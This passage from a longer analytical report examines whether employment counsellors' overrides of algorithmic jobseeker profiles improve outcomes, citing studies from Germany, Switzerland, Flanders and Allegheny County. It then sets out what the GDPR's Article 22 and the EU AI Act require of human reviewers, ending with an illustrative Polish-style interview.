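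An employment service could calculate this from its own records, but it would need a cut-off that staff cannot manipulate. Danish caseworkers could not change a jobseeker's age, but a Polish counsellor could raise a score from 59 to 60 by ticking a different answer. People on either side of the Polish limit might therefore differ in ways that the counsellor knew about but that were not in the file. The calculation also would not measure a tool's influence on people far from the cut-off, which may be greater or smaller.

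### The law, the screen and the office

The Austrian and Polish rules both made the counsellor responsible for the final decision, but what she can do with that responsibility depends partly on the information she sees. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, reports that Austrian counsellors got a single score with very little explanation, while the Dutch Work Profiler gave more extensive information. PPC Land's summary of the later court record describes supplementary information that explained each Austrian classification in detail. The two accounts may refer to different stages of the project or reflect different ideas of what counts as an explanation. A counsellor who can see that a low score rests on a health impairment can correct that specific point if the jobseeker has since recovered. Without an explanation, she can only compare the score with her general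 impression of the jobseeker.

Office habits can undermine a well-designed screen. Allhutter and colleagues warned that a score meant as a second opinion could become the first, especially where consultations lasted ten minutes. The counsellor would then start from the computed group and look for a reason to change it, instead of forming her own view first and comparing the two. This can happen without any change in the law if the appointment is short and the result appears at the start.

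Danish caseworkers had similar worries when Flügge and colleagues asked them about hypothetical tools at a workshop in 2019. Some feared that suggestions would offer too easy a solution in a job with little time. One compared using them to navigating by GPS and feared a loss of professional skill. Still, when asked whether software should help decide if a person should start gently with an internship, 20 of 21 voted for advice, one voted for no software, and nobody voted to let the software decide. Only nine or ten participants had worked in job centres, and later interviews made even simple decisions look more complicated.

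The caseworkers wanted advice that they could use to persuade a manager to pay for a medical report, or to convince a jobseeker that an internship had helped others in the same position. Advice used in this way strengthens the case for a decision that the caseworker already favours. She can cite the score only when it supports her, so an optional tool may have the most influence where it is least likely to correct her. One caseworker wanted warnings about earlier failed internships but did not want the system to archive them. Without a record, nobody could find out how selectively caseworkers used the advice.

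Managers can also change how much authority a tool has without changing its software. If an office reserves its training budget for one group, a counsellor may be free to disagree with the score but have nothing to offer a person outside that group. Jobseekers have good reason to care more about what help they can get than about who formally decides. Scott and colleagues held a workshop in Berlin with 13 unemployed migrants, who did not object to profiling as long as it gave them better guidance and did not deny them help. The Danish tool seems to meet that condition, since it denied nobody a programme, but its message apparently led some people to stop looking for work.

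## Whether human corrections make classifications better

An employment service may want its classifications to forecast accurately, to direct help to people who will benefit from it, and to be fair and lawful. These aims can conflict. Imagine an office with one place left on a training course, which its rules reserve for the person at the highest risk of long-term unemployment. Anna has an 80 percent chance of still being unemployed in a year without the course and a 78 percent chance with it. Bea's chance is 50 percent without the course and 30 percent with it. The software classifies Anna as high-risk and Bea as low-risk, but the counsellor swaps their classifications so that Bea gets the place.

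The swap is a mistake as a forecast, because Anna is more likely than Bea to stay unemployed. But it makes better use of the course, which lowers Bea's risk by 20 percentage points and Anna's by only two. It also breaks the office's rule, and anyone who thinks the worst-off should come first would call it unfair.

Junquera and Kern distinguish profiling models from targeting models. Profiling models use recorded data X to estimate the probability of a person's outcome without any intervention, Pr(Y(0) | X), while targeting models estimate it under each available programme d, Pr(Y(d) | X). Most employment services use profiling models. A counsellor may therefore be right to override an accurate risk score when a course would help someone else more.

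### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' forecasts with statistical ones in the 1950s, imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to be included in the formula, but it outweighs all the factors that are. In an employment office, the equivalent might be a signed contract for a job that starts next month, or a serious illness diagnosed yesterday.

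Meehl still thought that people should seldom depart from a formula, because they tend to see exceptions where there are none. Later research mostly supports this caution. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies of forecasts about health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average, and experts clearly did better in only a small minority of the studies.

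A few false alarms can cancel out the benefit of one correct override. Suppose a formula predicts that each of 100 jobseekers will find work, and 90 of them do. One of the other ten has an illness that rules out work, and the counsellor notices it and corrects the forecast. But she also overrides the forecast for five other people because of something that makes no difference, perhaps a gloomy manner or a shabby coat. On average, between four and five of them will find work anyway, so her six overrides raise the number of wrong forecasts from 10 to about 13. With a formula this accurate, her overrides reduce errors only if she makes no more than about one false alarm for each real obstacle she finds.

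Human judgement can add more when the formula is less accurate. If only 60 of the 100 found work, five false alarms and one real discovery would roughly cancel out. Many models of long-term unemployment are closer to 60 percent accuracy than to 90 percent, so counsellors do not need to be especially perceptive to improve on them.

### What German and Flemish counsellors know

*Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023), a German study, provides the most detailed comparison. It examines three forecasts for the same 1,158 people, who became unemployed in five regions between August 2012 and January 2013. Interviewers asked the jobseekers how likely they were to find a job within six months. Caseworkers separately recorded whether they expected the jobseeker to find one in that time, normally at the first meeting, which lasted about 50 minutes. The third forecast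 came from a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on the records of people who had become unemployed a year earlier.

| Source of the forecast | Share expected to find a job | Share of forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |
| Jobseekers | 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |

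Just over 53 percent of the jobseekers found a job in time. The caseworkers predicted this total almost exactly because their overly optimistic and overly pessimistic forecasts cancelled out, but they were the least accurate about individuals. The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, and none of the forecasts was very good, given that predicting a job for everyone would have been right 53 percent of the time.

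These caseworkers did not see the model's forecast, so they had nothing to override. But the figures allow an estimate of what would have happened if they had always insisted on their own view. They agreed with the model in roughly 60 percent of cases. In the other 40 percent exactly one of the two was right, since there were only two possible forecasts. If d is the share of disagreements in which the model was right, then

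0.40 × (2d − 1) = 0.647 − 0.597,

which gives a d of about 56 percent. Only 44 percent of the caseworkers' overrides would have been right, too few to reduce errors. Where the caseworker and the model agreed, they were right about 70 percent of the time. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to look at a case again, but not to let the caseworker win automatically.

The caseworkers had useful information that the model lacked. The model's forecast alone explained 8.4 percent of the variation in who found work. Adding the caseworkers' forecast raised this to 10.2 percent, adding the jobseekers' instead raised it to 13.0 percent, and combining all three raised it to 14.0 percent. The jobseekers' forecast added more than the caseworkers', perhaps because some jobseekers already had a promising interview or a former employer who wanted them back. A simple rule that predicted a job only when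 both the model's and the jobseeker's forecasts did was right in 66.2 percent of cases, although the researchers could not test it on new people.

A counsellor might therefore improve the forecast by giving more weight to the jobseeker's own expectation. However, the jobseekers answered an outside survey company that promised confidentiality. Van den Berg and colleagues advise employment services against having their own staff ask the question, because jobseekers might say what they think the service wants to hear.

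The caseworkers did best on one type of error, which was expecting a job for people who did not find one in time. They made this error for 43 percent of these people, a smaller share than the model or the jobseekers themselves. A service that mainly wants to avoid overlooking people in need might prefer the caseworkers' forecasts for this reason, though they did better mostly because they were more pessimistic. When the researchers adjusted the model so that it predicted jobs less often and identified the same share of the people who did find work as the caseworkers had, its error rate was only 34 percent.

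A Flemish study is more favourable to counsellors. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared jobseekers who entered job-search counselling through the risk score, through a counsellor's selection or by their own choice. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's job prospects that the score did not capture. The employment service used the algorithm to assign only a small fraction of the people in the study.

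The German and Flemish results are compatible, because a counsellor may be worse than a model at sorting all jobseekers but still identify some whose risk the model gets wrong. Only the second skill matters for occasional overrides. Danish caseworkers' informal labels may contain this kind of knowledge, but nobody has tested them. The Flemish finding also concerns jobseekers' prospects, and people with poor prospects do not necessarily benefit most from counselling. Sebastian Ernst and his colleagues are now studying whether to select people by risk or by how much they respond to help.

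### Two Swiss experiments

In 2005, Switzerland tested a tool that predicted which programme would help each jobseeker most. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes the experiment, which took place in 21 employment offices and ended that December. The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and used 137 others as a control group. The tool had learned from the records of about 460,000 earlier jobseekers. For each option, it showed how many months of stable employment the person could expect in the next year, counting only jobs that lasted at least three months.

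For one jobseeker, the tool predicted 6.7 months of work with no programme for the time being, 6.1 after a computer course, 5.7 after further training, 4.1 after a language course, 3.0 after a subsidised employment programme and 2.7 after a job-search course. It marked the first two options as the best and left the choice of a particular course to the caseworker, who might know about waiting lists or the right level of English.

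Caseworkers could ignore the tool, and most did. Those with access to the predictions chose the option with the highest prediction for 12 percent of jobseekers and one of the options marked as best for 29 percent. The control group, which had never seen the predictions, chose these options at the same rates. Fifteen percent of the caseworkers with access never opened the predictions, and the group as a whole looked them up for only 37 percent of their jobseekers. Even when caseworkers looked at a prediction, it had no clear effect on which programme they chose.

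The experiment cannot show whether the caseworkers were right to ignore the advice, because too few followed it for the researchers to compare the results. Behncke and colleagues cite two earlier Swiss studies that suggest the caseworkers had room to improve, since caseworkers' choices of programme in those studies seemed to do no more for employment than random allocation.

But many caseworkers put other goals ahead of getting people into work quickly. When researchers asked about their primary goal for low-skilled jobseekers, about 40 percent said improving the person's situation, 35 percent lasting employment and 25 percent rapid employment. Swiss law put most weight on rapid employment and none on personal wellbeing. A caseworker who sends a lonely man on a course to get him out of the house may therefore achieve her goal even if the course doesn't help him find work quickly, as the law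 intended.

In a later Swiss experiment, caseworkers did respond to predictions, but in the wrong direction. The employment service of the canton of Fribourg used an algorithm to predict how long each new jobseeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could give more support to people at risk of long unemployment. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) covers 3,183 cases handled by 86 caseworkers, mostly in the winter of 2013 to 2014. The caseworkers first recorded their own forecast, and in a random half of the cases they then saw the algorithm's forecast.

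The predictions changed the caseworkers' expectations, but led them to do more for people with good prospects. Caseworkers were more likely to invite jobseekers who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly to a second meeting within a month, and these people left unemployment sooner than similar people whose caseworkers had not seen the prediction.

Arni and Körtner explain this by the caseworkers' concern for their reputation. A supervisor may blame the caseworker if someone with a short predicted spell of unemployment is still out of work months later, but a long predicted spell gives the caseworker an excuse. Ordinary creaming does not fit the results, because caseworkers who saw no prediction did not put more effort into people they expected to find work quickly. The effect was also strongest when both the caseworker and the algorithm expected a short spell, which fits the reputation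 explanation. The experiment did not measure fear of blame directly, so other motives remain possible. Whatever the motive, seeing the prediction did not lead caseworkers to give more help to the people the canton wanted them to help.

Improving classifications is only one way to make a service more effective. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) propose a method for comparing better predictions with more places or better programmes. In a simplified model they discuss, extra places are worth far more than better predictions when a programme can serve only a few people. An employment service could apply the same comparison to its counsellors' time, since checking classifications leaves them less time with jobseekers.

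### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County let researchers test whether staff notice wrong scores. After the county introduced its screening tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed staff scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using decisions up to December 2017.

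Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among families shown with a score from 11 to 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The extra visits seem to have been justified, because social workers accepted for services more than half of the visited families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other visited families.

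Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They decided against investigating 34 percent of the highest-risk cases, where investigation was the default. This rose to 43 percent when the default applied only because of the fault, so they still investigated most of these families. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data in a later paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, taking account of the type of allegation and the staff member who handled the call. They found a hint that staff deferred too much to the default when it was wrong, but there were only 41 such cases.

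The study is unusually strong evidence because it covers real decisions. However, the fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Researchers also have findings only for the families that social workers visited, and some children in the other families may have needed help.

The staff had an advantage that counsellors often lack, because they heard the call and could open the administrative records, which still contained the correct information. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The result shows that experienced people can catch faulty data if they can see the original records. It is weaker evidence that they could improve on a score calculated from correct data.

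Staff also reduced the racial gap in investigations that the tool would have produced alone. With the same overall number of investigations, the tool would have selected 66 percent of the referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the rest, a gap of 15 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, the figures were 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points, the same as before the tool was introduced. Whether the smaller gap is fairer depends on how many children in each group were in danger.

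Fogliato and colleagues cite Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a risk assessment tool's low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

### Hiring managers and probation officers

Managers in private companies did worse than the Allegheny staff. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and new employees stayed about 15 percent longer after the firms began to use it. Managers could still make exceptions, for example by hiring an applicant rated yellow when one rated green was available.

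Managers who made more exceptions had employees who left sooner, even when their applicants were similar. When managers passed over a green applicant for a yellow one and hired the green applicant later, the green applicant tended to stay longer. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign that the employees hired as exceptions were more productive, so managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter employment in exchange for better work. The most likely explanation is that managers trusted their impressions too much or favoured people they liked.

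Overrides in probation have a similarly poor record. Thomas Cohen and colleagues found that when American federal probation officers overrode a risk level, they nearly always raised it. The people they moved were rearrested at rates that fitted the original level better than the new one. In a 2018 study of a widely used risk assessment in Quebec, Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent also found that the assessments predicted reoffending less well after staff had adjusted them.

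### Information, feedback and aims

The Allegheny staff did better than the hiring managers and probation officers because they could compare the score with specific facts that bore directly on the decision. Meeting the person was not enough, since the managers and officers had done that too. A counsellor who overrides a classification because a jobseeker has a signed contract is relying on the kind of fact the Allegheny staff used. Overriding it because the jobseeker seems unmotivated is more like what the hiring managers did, though the override may still be right.

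Counsellors also have few chances to learn from their mistakes. Behncke and colleagues point out that Swiss caseworkers usually knew why somebody had left the register but not what happened afterwards. If the person lost the new job, another caseworker or office might handle the case, or the person might not register again.

Even with perfect information about her own clients, a caseworker would learn little about how well programmes work, because she sees too few people. If she sent 25 people to each of two courses, and every participant had a 50% chance of finding work, luck alone would often produce a difference of about 14 percentage points between the courses. After a year, she might wrongly conclude that one course was much better. An analysis of data on hundreds of thousands of people can detect smaller differences, although it may miss why a course suits a particular person.

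The errors people notice also depend on what they are trying to avoid. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that at the Allegheny hotline, a needless investigation burdens a family, but a missed danger can end in a child's death. This may be why staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Shawn Bushway and colleagues found a different pattern among judges in Maryland, who sometimes received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was too low.

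Counsellors may be selective in the same way. Where an office earns bonuses for getting people into work, as in Poland, each override could be accurate, yet together the overrides could shift help away from people with poor prospects.

### When the classification changes the outcome

A jobseeker's outcome a year later may not show whether an override was correct, because the classification affects what help the person gets, and that help may affect whether they find work.

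Suppose 100 jobseekers each have a 60 percent chance of still being unemployed after a year without help, and a 40 percent chance with it. If the software classifies them all as low-risk, they get no help and 60 are still unemployed a year later. An evaluator would count those 60 as wrong forecasts. If a counsellor moves all 100 to the high-risk group, they get help and only 40 are still unemployed. The evaluator would then count the 60 who found work as wrong forecasts. The number of errors is the same in both cases, although 20 more people have jobs after the counsellor's correction.

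A wrong classification can also appear correct because it affects how much help a jobseeker gets. Somebody wrongly placed in Poland's profile III might have stayed unemployed for lack of help, which would seem to confirm the profile. In Fribourg, a prediction of a short unemployment spell led caseworkers to do more for the person, which helped shorten the spell. An evaluator who compared predictions with outcomes would mistake some of the effect of the caseworkers' effort for accuracy in the algorithm.

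In several of the studies of human judgement, too, acting on a judgement could change the outcome used to test it. If German caseworkers gave more support to people they expected to stay unemployed, and some of them found jobs because of it, those forecasts counted as wrong. This affected the model less, because it was trained on data from people who had received the usual support. American probation officers who moved people to a higher risk level also supervised them more closely. Closer supervision would make the overrides look less accurate than they were if it prevented some crimes, but more accurate if it led to more arrests for minor offences.

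A randomised trial could test whether counsellors' overrides lead to better results without requiring researchers to decide which classification was correct. Whenever a counsellor wanted to override a classification, the computer would choose at random whether hers or the software's took effect. Researchers would then compare employment a year later between people who got the counsellors' classifications and those who got the software's.

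Such a trial would need about 3,000 overrides, 1,500 in each group, to reliably detect a rise in employment from 40 to 45 percent. Counsellors in Catalonia changed 20 percent of the results, and at that rate an office network could collect enough overrides from about 15,000 classifications. At Poland's early rate of 0.58 percent, it would need more than 500,000.

The trial would also force some counsellors to leave people in groups they thought were wrong for them. A service could exempt cases with clear evidence, such as a medical report, and randomise only the doubtful ones. The results would then apply only to overrides based on a counsellor's judgement. These are also the overrides whose value is least certain. The service still could not tell from employment figures whether counsellors had treated similar people alike.

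## What European law requires of the human reviewer

The evidence that counsellors improve on their tools is mixed, but two European laws rely heavily on counsellors' involvement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers to build certain AI systems so that people can supervise them, although these rules do not yet apply as of December 2026.

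### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An employment service would normally need such a law, because a jobseeker who depends on the service is hardly free to refuse consent. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses health data, such as disability, which Poland's software took into account.

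Article 22 does not apply if a counsellor really makes the decision. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addresses what this requires in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, which it put out for consultation in March 2025. The document draws on guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and a review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a counsellor confirms every profile without considering it, the decision is still solely automated, even if her name is in the file.

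Constant agreement with the automated classifications is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a counsellor's review is a formality, since she may have reached the same results on her own.

Evidence of what staff did can therefore decide a case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to block drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their involvement had been much more than symbolic.

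### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes (case C-634/21). A lender had turned down a German woman after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained only the general method and argued that its customers made the decisions.

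The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in people's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, Article 22 therefore applies if the outcome depends mainly on the score, even when a human makes the final decision.

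In an employment service, the same organisation usually produces the score and makes the decision, so the gap is smaller. Austria's highest administrative court nevertheless relied on the judgment when it sent the case about the AMS tool back to the lower court. No court has said how much influence is too much. If counsellors follow the score in 80 percent of the cases in which they would have decided otherwise, the score clearly matters a great deal, but at 30 percent lawyers could argue either way.

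The timing of human review also matters. In its advice on Article 22, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that authorities may use software to select people for closer examination without a special law, provided that they first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination and then reassess it periodically. A government letter from the Eerste Kamer adds the condition that any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. A tool that picks jobseekers for an early appointment may not meet this condition, because those it passes over start waiting before any counsellor has looked at their cases. It is debatable whether a few months' wait affects them significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

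In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation of an automated decision in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might suffice. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must see the information and weigh the company's interests against the customer's. The Polish labour ministry's policy of keeping its formula from jobseekers would be hard to defend under this judgment, at least for decisions within Article 22.

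### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR governs how a particular decision is made, while Article 14 of the AI Act governs the design of the tool. Developers of "high-risk" systems must enable human overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

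These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. They set no minimum override rate, which is sensible because a good tool may need few corrections. But an override button and an hour's training on automation bias could satisfy much of Article 14 even in an office where the manager discourages staff from using the button. Article 26 offers a better argument against such a manager because it requires overseers to have the necessary "authority" and "support".

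Under a 2026 amendment, organisations no longer have to ensure that all staff who work with AI know enough about it, and only have to take measures to help staff learn. This general duty is separate from the training that Article 26 requires for overseers of high-risk systems.

### Which employment tools are high-risk

The high-risk list in Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the European Commission interprets the list. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

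The European Commission counts employment and training services among these essential services. It also interprets eligibility to include the level of service a person receives, so a tool that sorts jobseekers into groups with different programmes would be covered. Its examples of high-risk systems include one that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit and one that ranks applications for unemployment support when resources are short. Software that matches jobseekers with vacancies is high-risk under a different heading, recruitment, even if caseworkers use its suggestions only as advice.

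Adding a counsellor does not change any of this. Developers can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as translating an application or turning a conversation into a written summary that the caseworker checks. But a listed system that profiles people never qualifies, and predicting a jobseeker's prospects from personal data is profiling.

Denmark's abolished risk score is harder to classify, because it did not determine who could enter a programme. The Commission's draft leaves out some tools of this kind, such as one that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable support services without evaluating eligibility. An office that later used such suggestions to decide who gets support first might no longer be able to rely on that example.

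A simple points system may fall outside the Act. An "AI system" must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and the European Commission stresses that not all automated decision-making software does this. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules which people alone have defined. This seems to describe the Catalan scale, whose weights came from human intuition. Poland's system was similar, though a statistician used data to adjust the points and cut-offs. Once the ministry had fixed these, the software only added up each person's points and compared the total with the cut-offs.

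The Polish scale was probably not an AI system, because adding up points is much simpler than the chains of reasoning in an expert system. A new annex in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does list "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI system that inspection bodies may assess, so hand-written knowledge does not by itself exclude software from the legal definition of an AI system. But the annex sorts systems that already meet that definition, so it does not show that the scale meets it.

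Statistical scores are more likely to meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, and a neural network like Sweden's certainly would. Logistic regression is less clear, because Commission guidelines from 2025 place some uses of it outside the definition as basic data processing. It would be odd if an employment service could avoid the Act by choosing an older statistical method that sorts people about as accurately as a newer one. The GDPR has no such gap, since Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind, including calculations simple enough to do by hand.

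### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. This was one reason for the postponement.

| High-risk tool in a public employment service | When the duties apply |
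|---|---|
| In use from 2 December 2027 or later | From the start |
| In use before that date, with a significant change of design afterwards | From the change |
| In use before that date and not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |

A service that introduces a risk score in early 2027 and does not change its design could therefore use the score for more than three years without having to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act. But Article 22 of the GDPR applies from the first day.

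### What regulators look for

*Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Dutch authority had issued its guidelines. The authority's earlier consultation paper is more specific than either law about what a reviewer needs. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, addresses many of the same points in its 2025 paper on oversight but says that it offers no legal interpretation. Neither paper binds an employment service in another country, though a national authority or court may find them persuasive.

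Reviewers must have authority in practice. As an example of someone who lacks it, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who sees that a monitoring program has blamed the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system. A competent reviewer knows the subject and broadly understands how the tool works. A good check is whether the reviewer could make the decision without the tool. If one person cannot know both the subject and the algorithm well enough, the regulator suggests using a team.

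The reviewer should have access to facts that the tool lacks and be free to ask the person for more. The authority warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to decide what is relevant. It sets no minimum time for the review, since that depends on the decision, but regards daily quotas as a bad sign.

The authority uses the Polish case to illustrate why reviewers need freedom from pressure. It cites a counsellor from the pilot study who remembered a trainer, one of the tool's designers, warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The ministry later tried to encourage corrections, but some of its counsellors had learned the opposite before the system started. The authority advises that reviewers should not be punished for honest mistakes, though the organisation should still check the quality of their work.

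Removing the threat of punishment may not be enough. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A counsellor whose office earns bonuses for placements may likewise favour people who will find work quickly, without being told to.

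For this reason the EDPS recommends that organisations treat a tool as automated by default when staff rely on it heavily. It mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers kept the tool's result in 95 percent of cases. We cannot tell from this figure alone whether the officers agreed with the result or simply deferred to it.

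The Dutch authority proposes a more informative test, in which wrong results are planted to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security similarly projects images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. If an office planted 50 wrong profiles and its counsellors corrected five, they would be catching about 10 percent of such errors. Estimating this share from the Polish override figures would require guessing how often the tool was wrong. The office would have to use invented cases or correct the planted errors before they affected anyone. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

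### Whether a human safeguard protects the tool

Some critics think that rules of this kind help to defend the tool more than they protect the person it assesses. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents from around the world, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that most research shows people cannot do the supervising that these policies require. In his view, the policies then make matters worse, because an agency can justify a faulty or controversial tool by pointing to the human who checks it, and the agency and the vendor can blame that human when something goes wrong.

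In an employment office, a jobseeker wrongly placed in profile III could be told that a counsellor had made the final decision, even if that counsellor had only a few minutes, did not know how the points worked and had not chosen the questions.

Green's argument fits Article 22 of the GDPR better than the AI Act. A service that shows enough human involvement escapes Article 22's restriction, whether or not its tool is any good. The Austrian litigation depended largely on what counsellors did with the score, and much less on whether the groups made sense. Other GDPR rules, such as those on fairness and accurate data, still apply but attract less attention. Under the AI Act, a counsellor's involvement does not exempt a high-risk tool from any requirement, and the developer also has to meet requirements on data, accuracy and risk management.

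One reply to Green is that removing the human reviewer would be worse for people whose circumstances the designers did not foresee. For example, the form had no suitable answer for a homeless Polish jobseeker, and only the counsellor could do anything about it. Some counsellors handled this badly, but software alone would not have detected the problem. In Allegheny County, staff caught many scores that a software fault had made too low.

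Green accepts this point and notes that algorithms cannot adapt to new or marginal cases. He rejects both abandoning human oversight and banning algorithms. He wants an agency to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. His claim that people cannot supervise algorithms is too broad, given the Allegheny findings, but his demand for evidence is sound. Before it began five years of profiling, the Polish ministry could have run a small test of whether counsellors corrected wrong profiles in the time they would have.

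### A Polish-style interview under these tests

The following is an illustration, not a ruling. The GDPR applied only during the last year or so of Poland's profiling, and the Constitutional Tribunal decided case K 53/16 on other grounds.

The imaginary 52-year-old woman hesitated over how soon she could start work, and a single tick then moved her into profile III. Suppose the counsellor accepts the profile after a four-minute interview.

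The result closes most programmes to the woman, so it affects her significantly. It is harder to say whether the decision is solely automated. The counsellor's tick decided the outcome, but she was recording an answer and may not have known that it would move the woman across the limit. She influenced the result without judging which group was right. If the counsellor had picked the answer in order to reach profile III, she would have made the decision herself, but secretly. The office, which must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR, would have no record of her reasons.

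| What the reviewer needs | What this counsellor has | Likely assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She may choose another profile, unless her manager forbids it | Met on paper, and in some offices in practice |
| Competence | She knows the programmes and local jobs, but not how the points work | Partly met |
| Time | Four minutes for 16 questions and the decision | Probably not met |
| Information | She has the file and the woman's answers, but no explanation of the result | Partly met |
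| Freedom from pressure | The screen warns her that the system registers changes | Doubtful, and not met if she expects trouble |

These answers make a strong case that the decision was solely automated. The early override rate of 0.58 percent would support that conclusion but not prove it. If the decision was solely automated, the service would need a law that authorises such decisions and protects the jobseeker, for example by letting her contest the result. Polish jobseekers had no right to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act would probably not help her, since the points scale is unlikely to be an AI system.

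A small change to the interview could alter the assessment under Article 22. Suppose the screen showed that the woman was exactly on the limit and that one uncertain answer had put her there. The counsellor could ask why she hesitated, learn that she needed two weeks to arrange care for her mother, and decide whether profile III made sense. If the counsellor was free to change the profile and had time to consider it, the decision would be the counsellor's own, even if she kept the profile.
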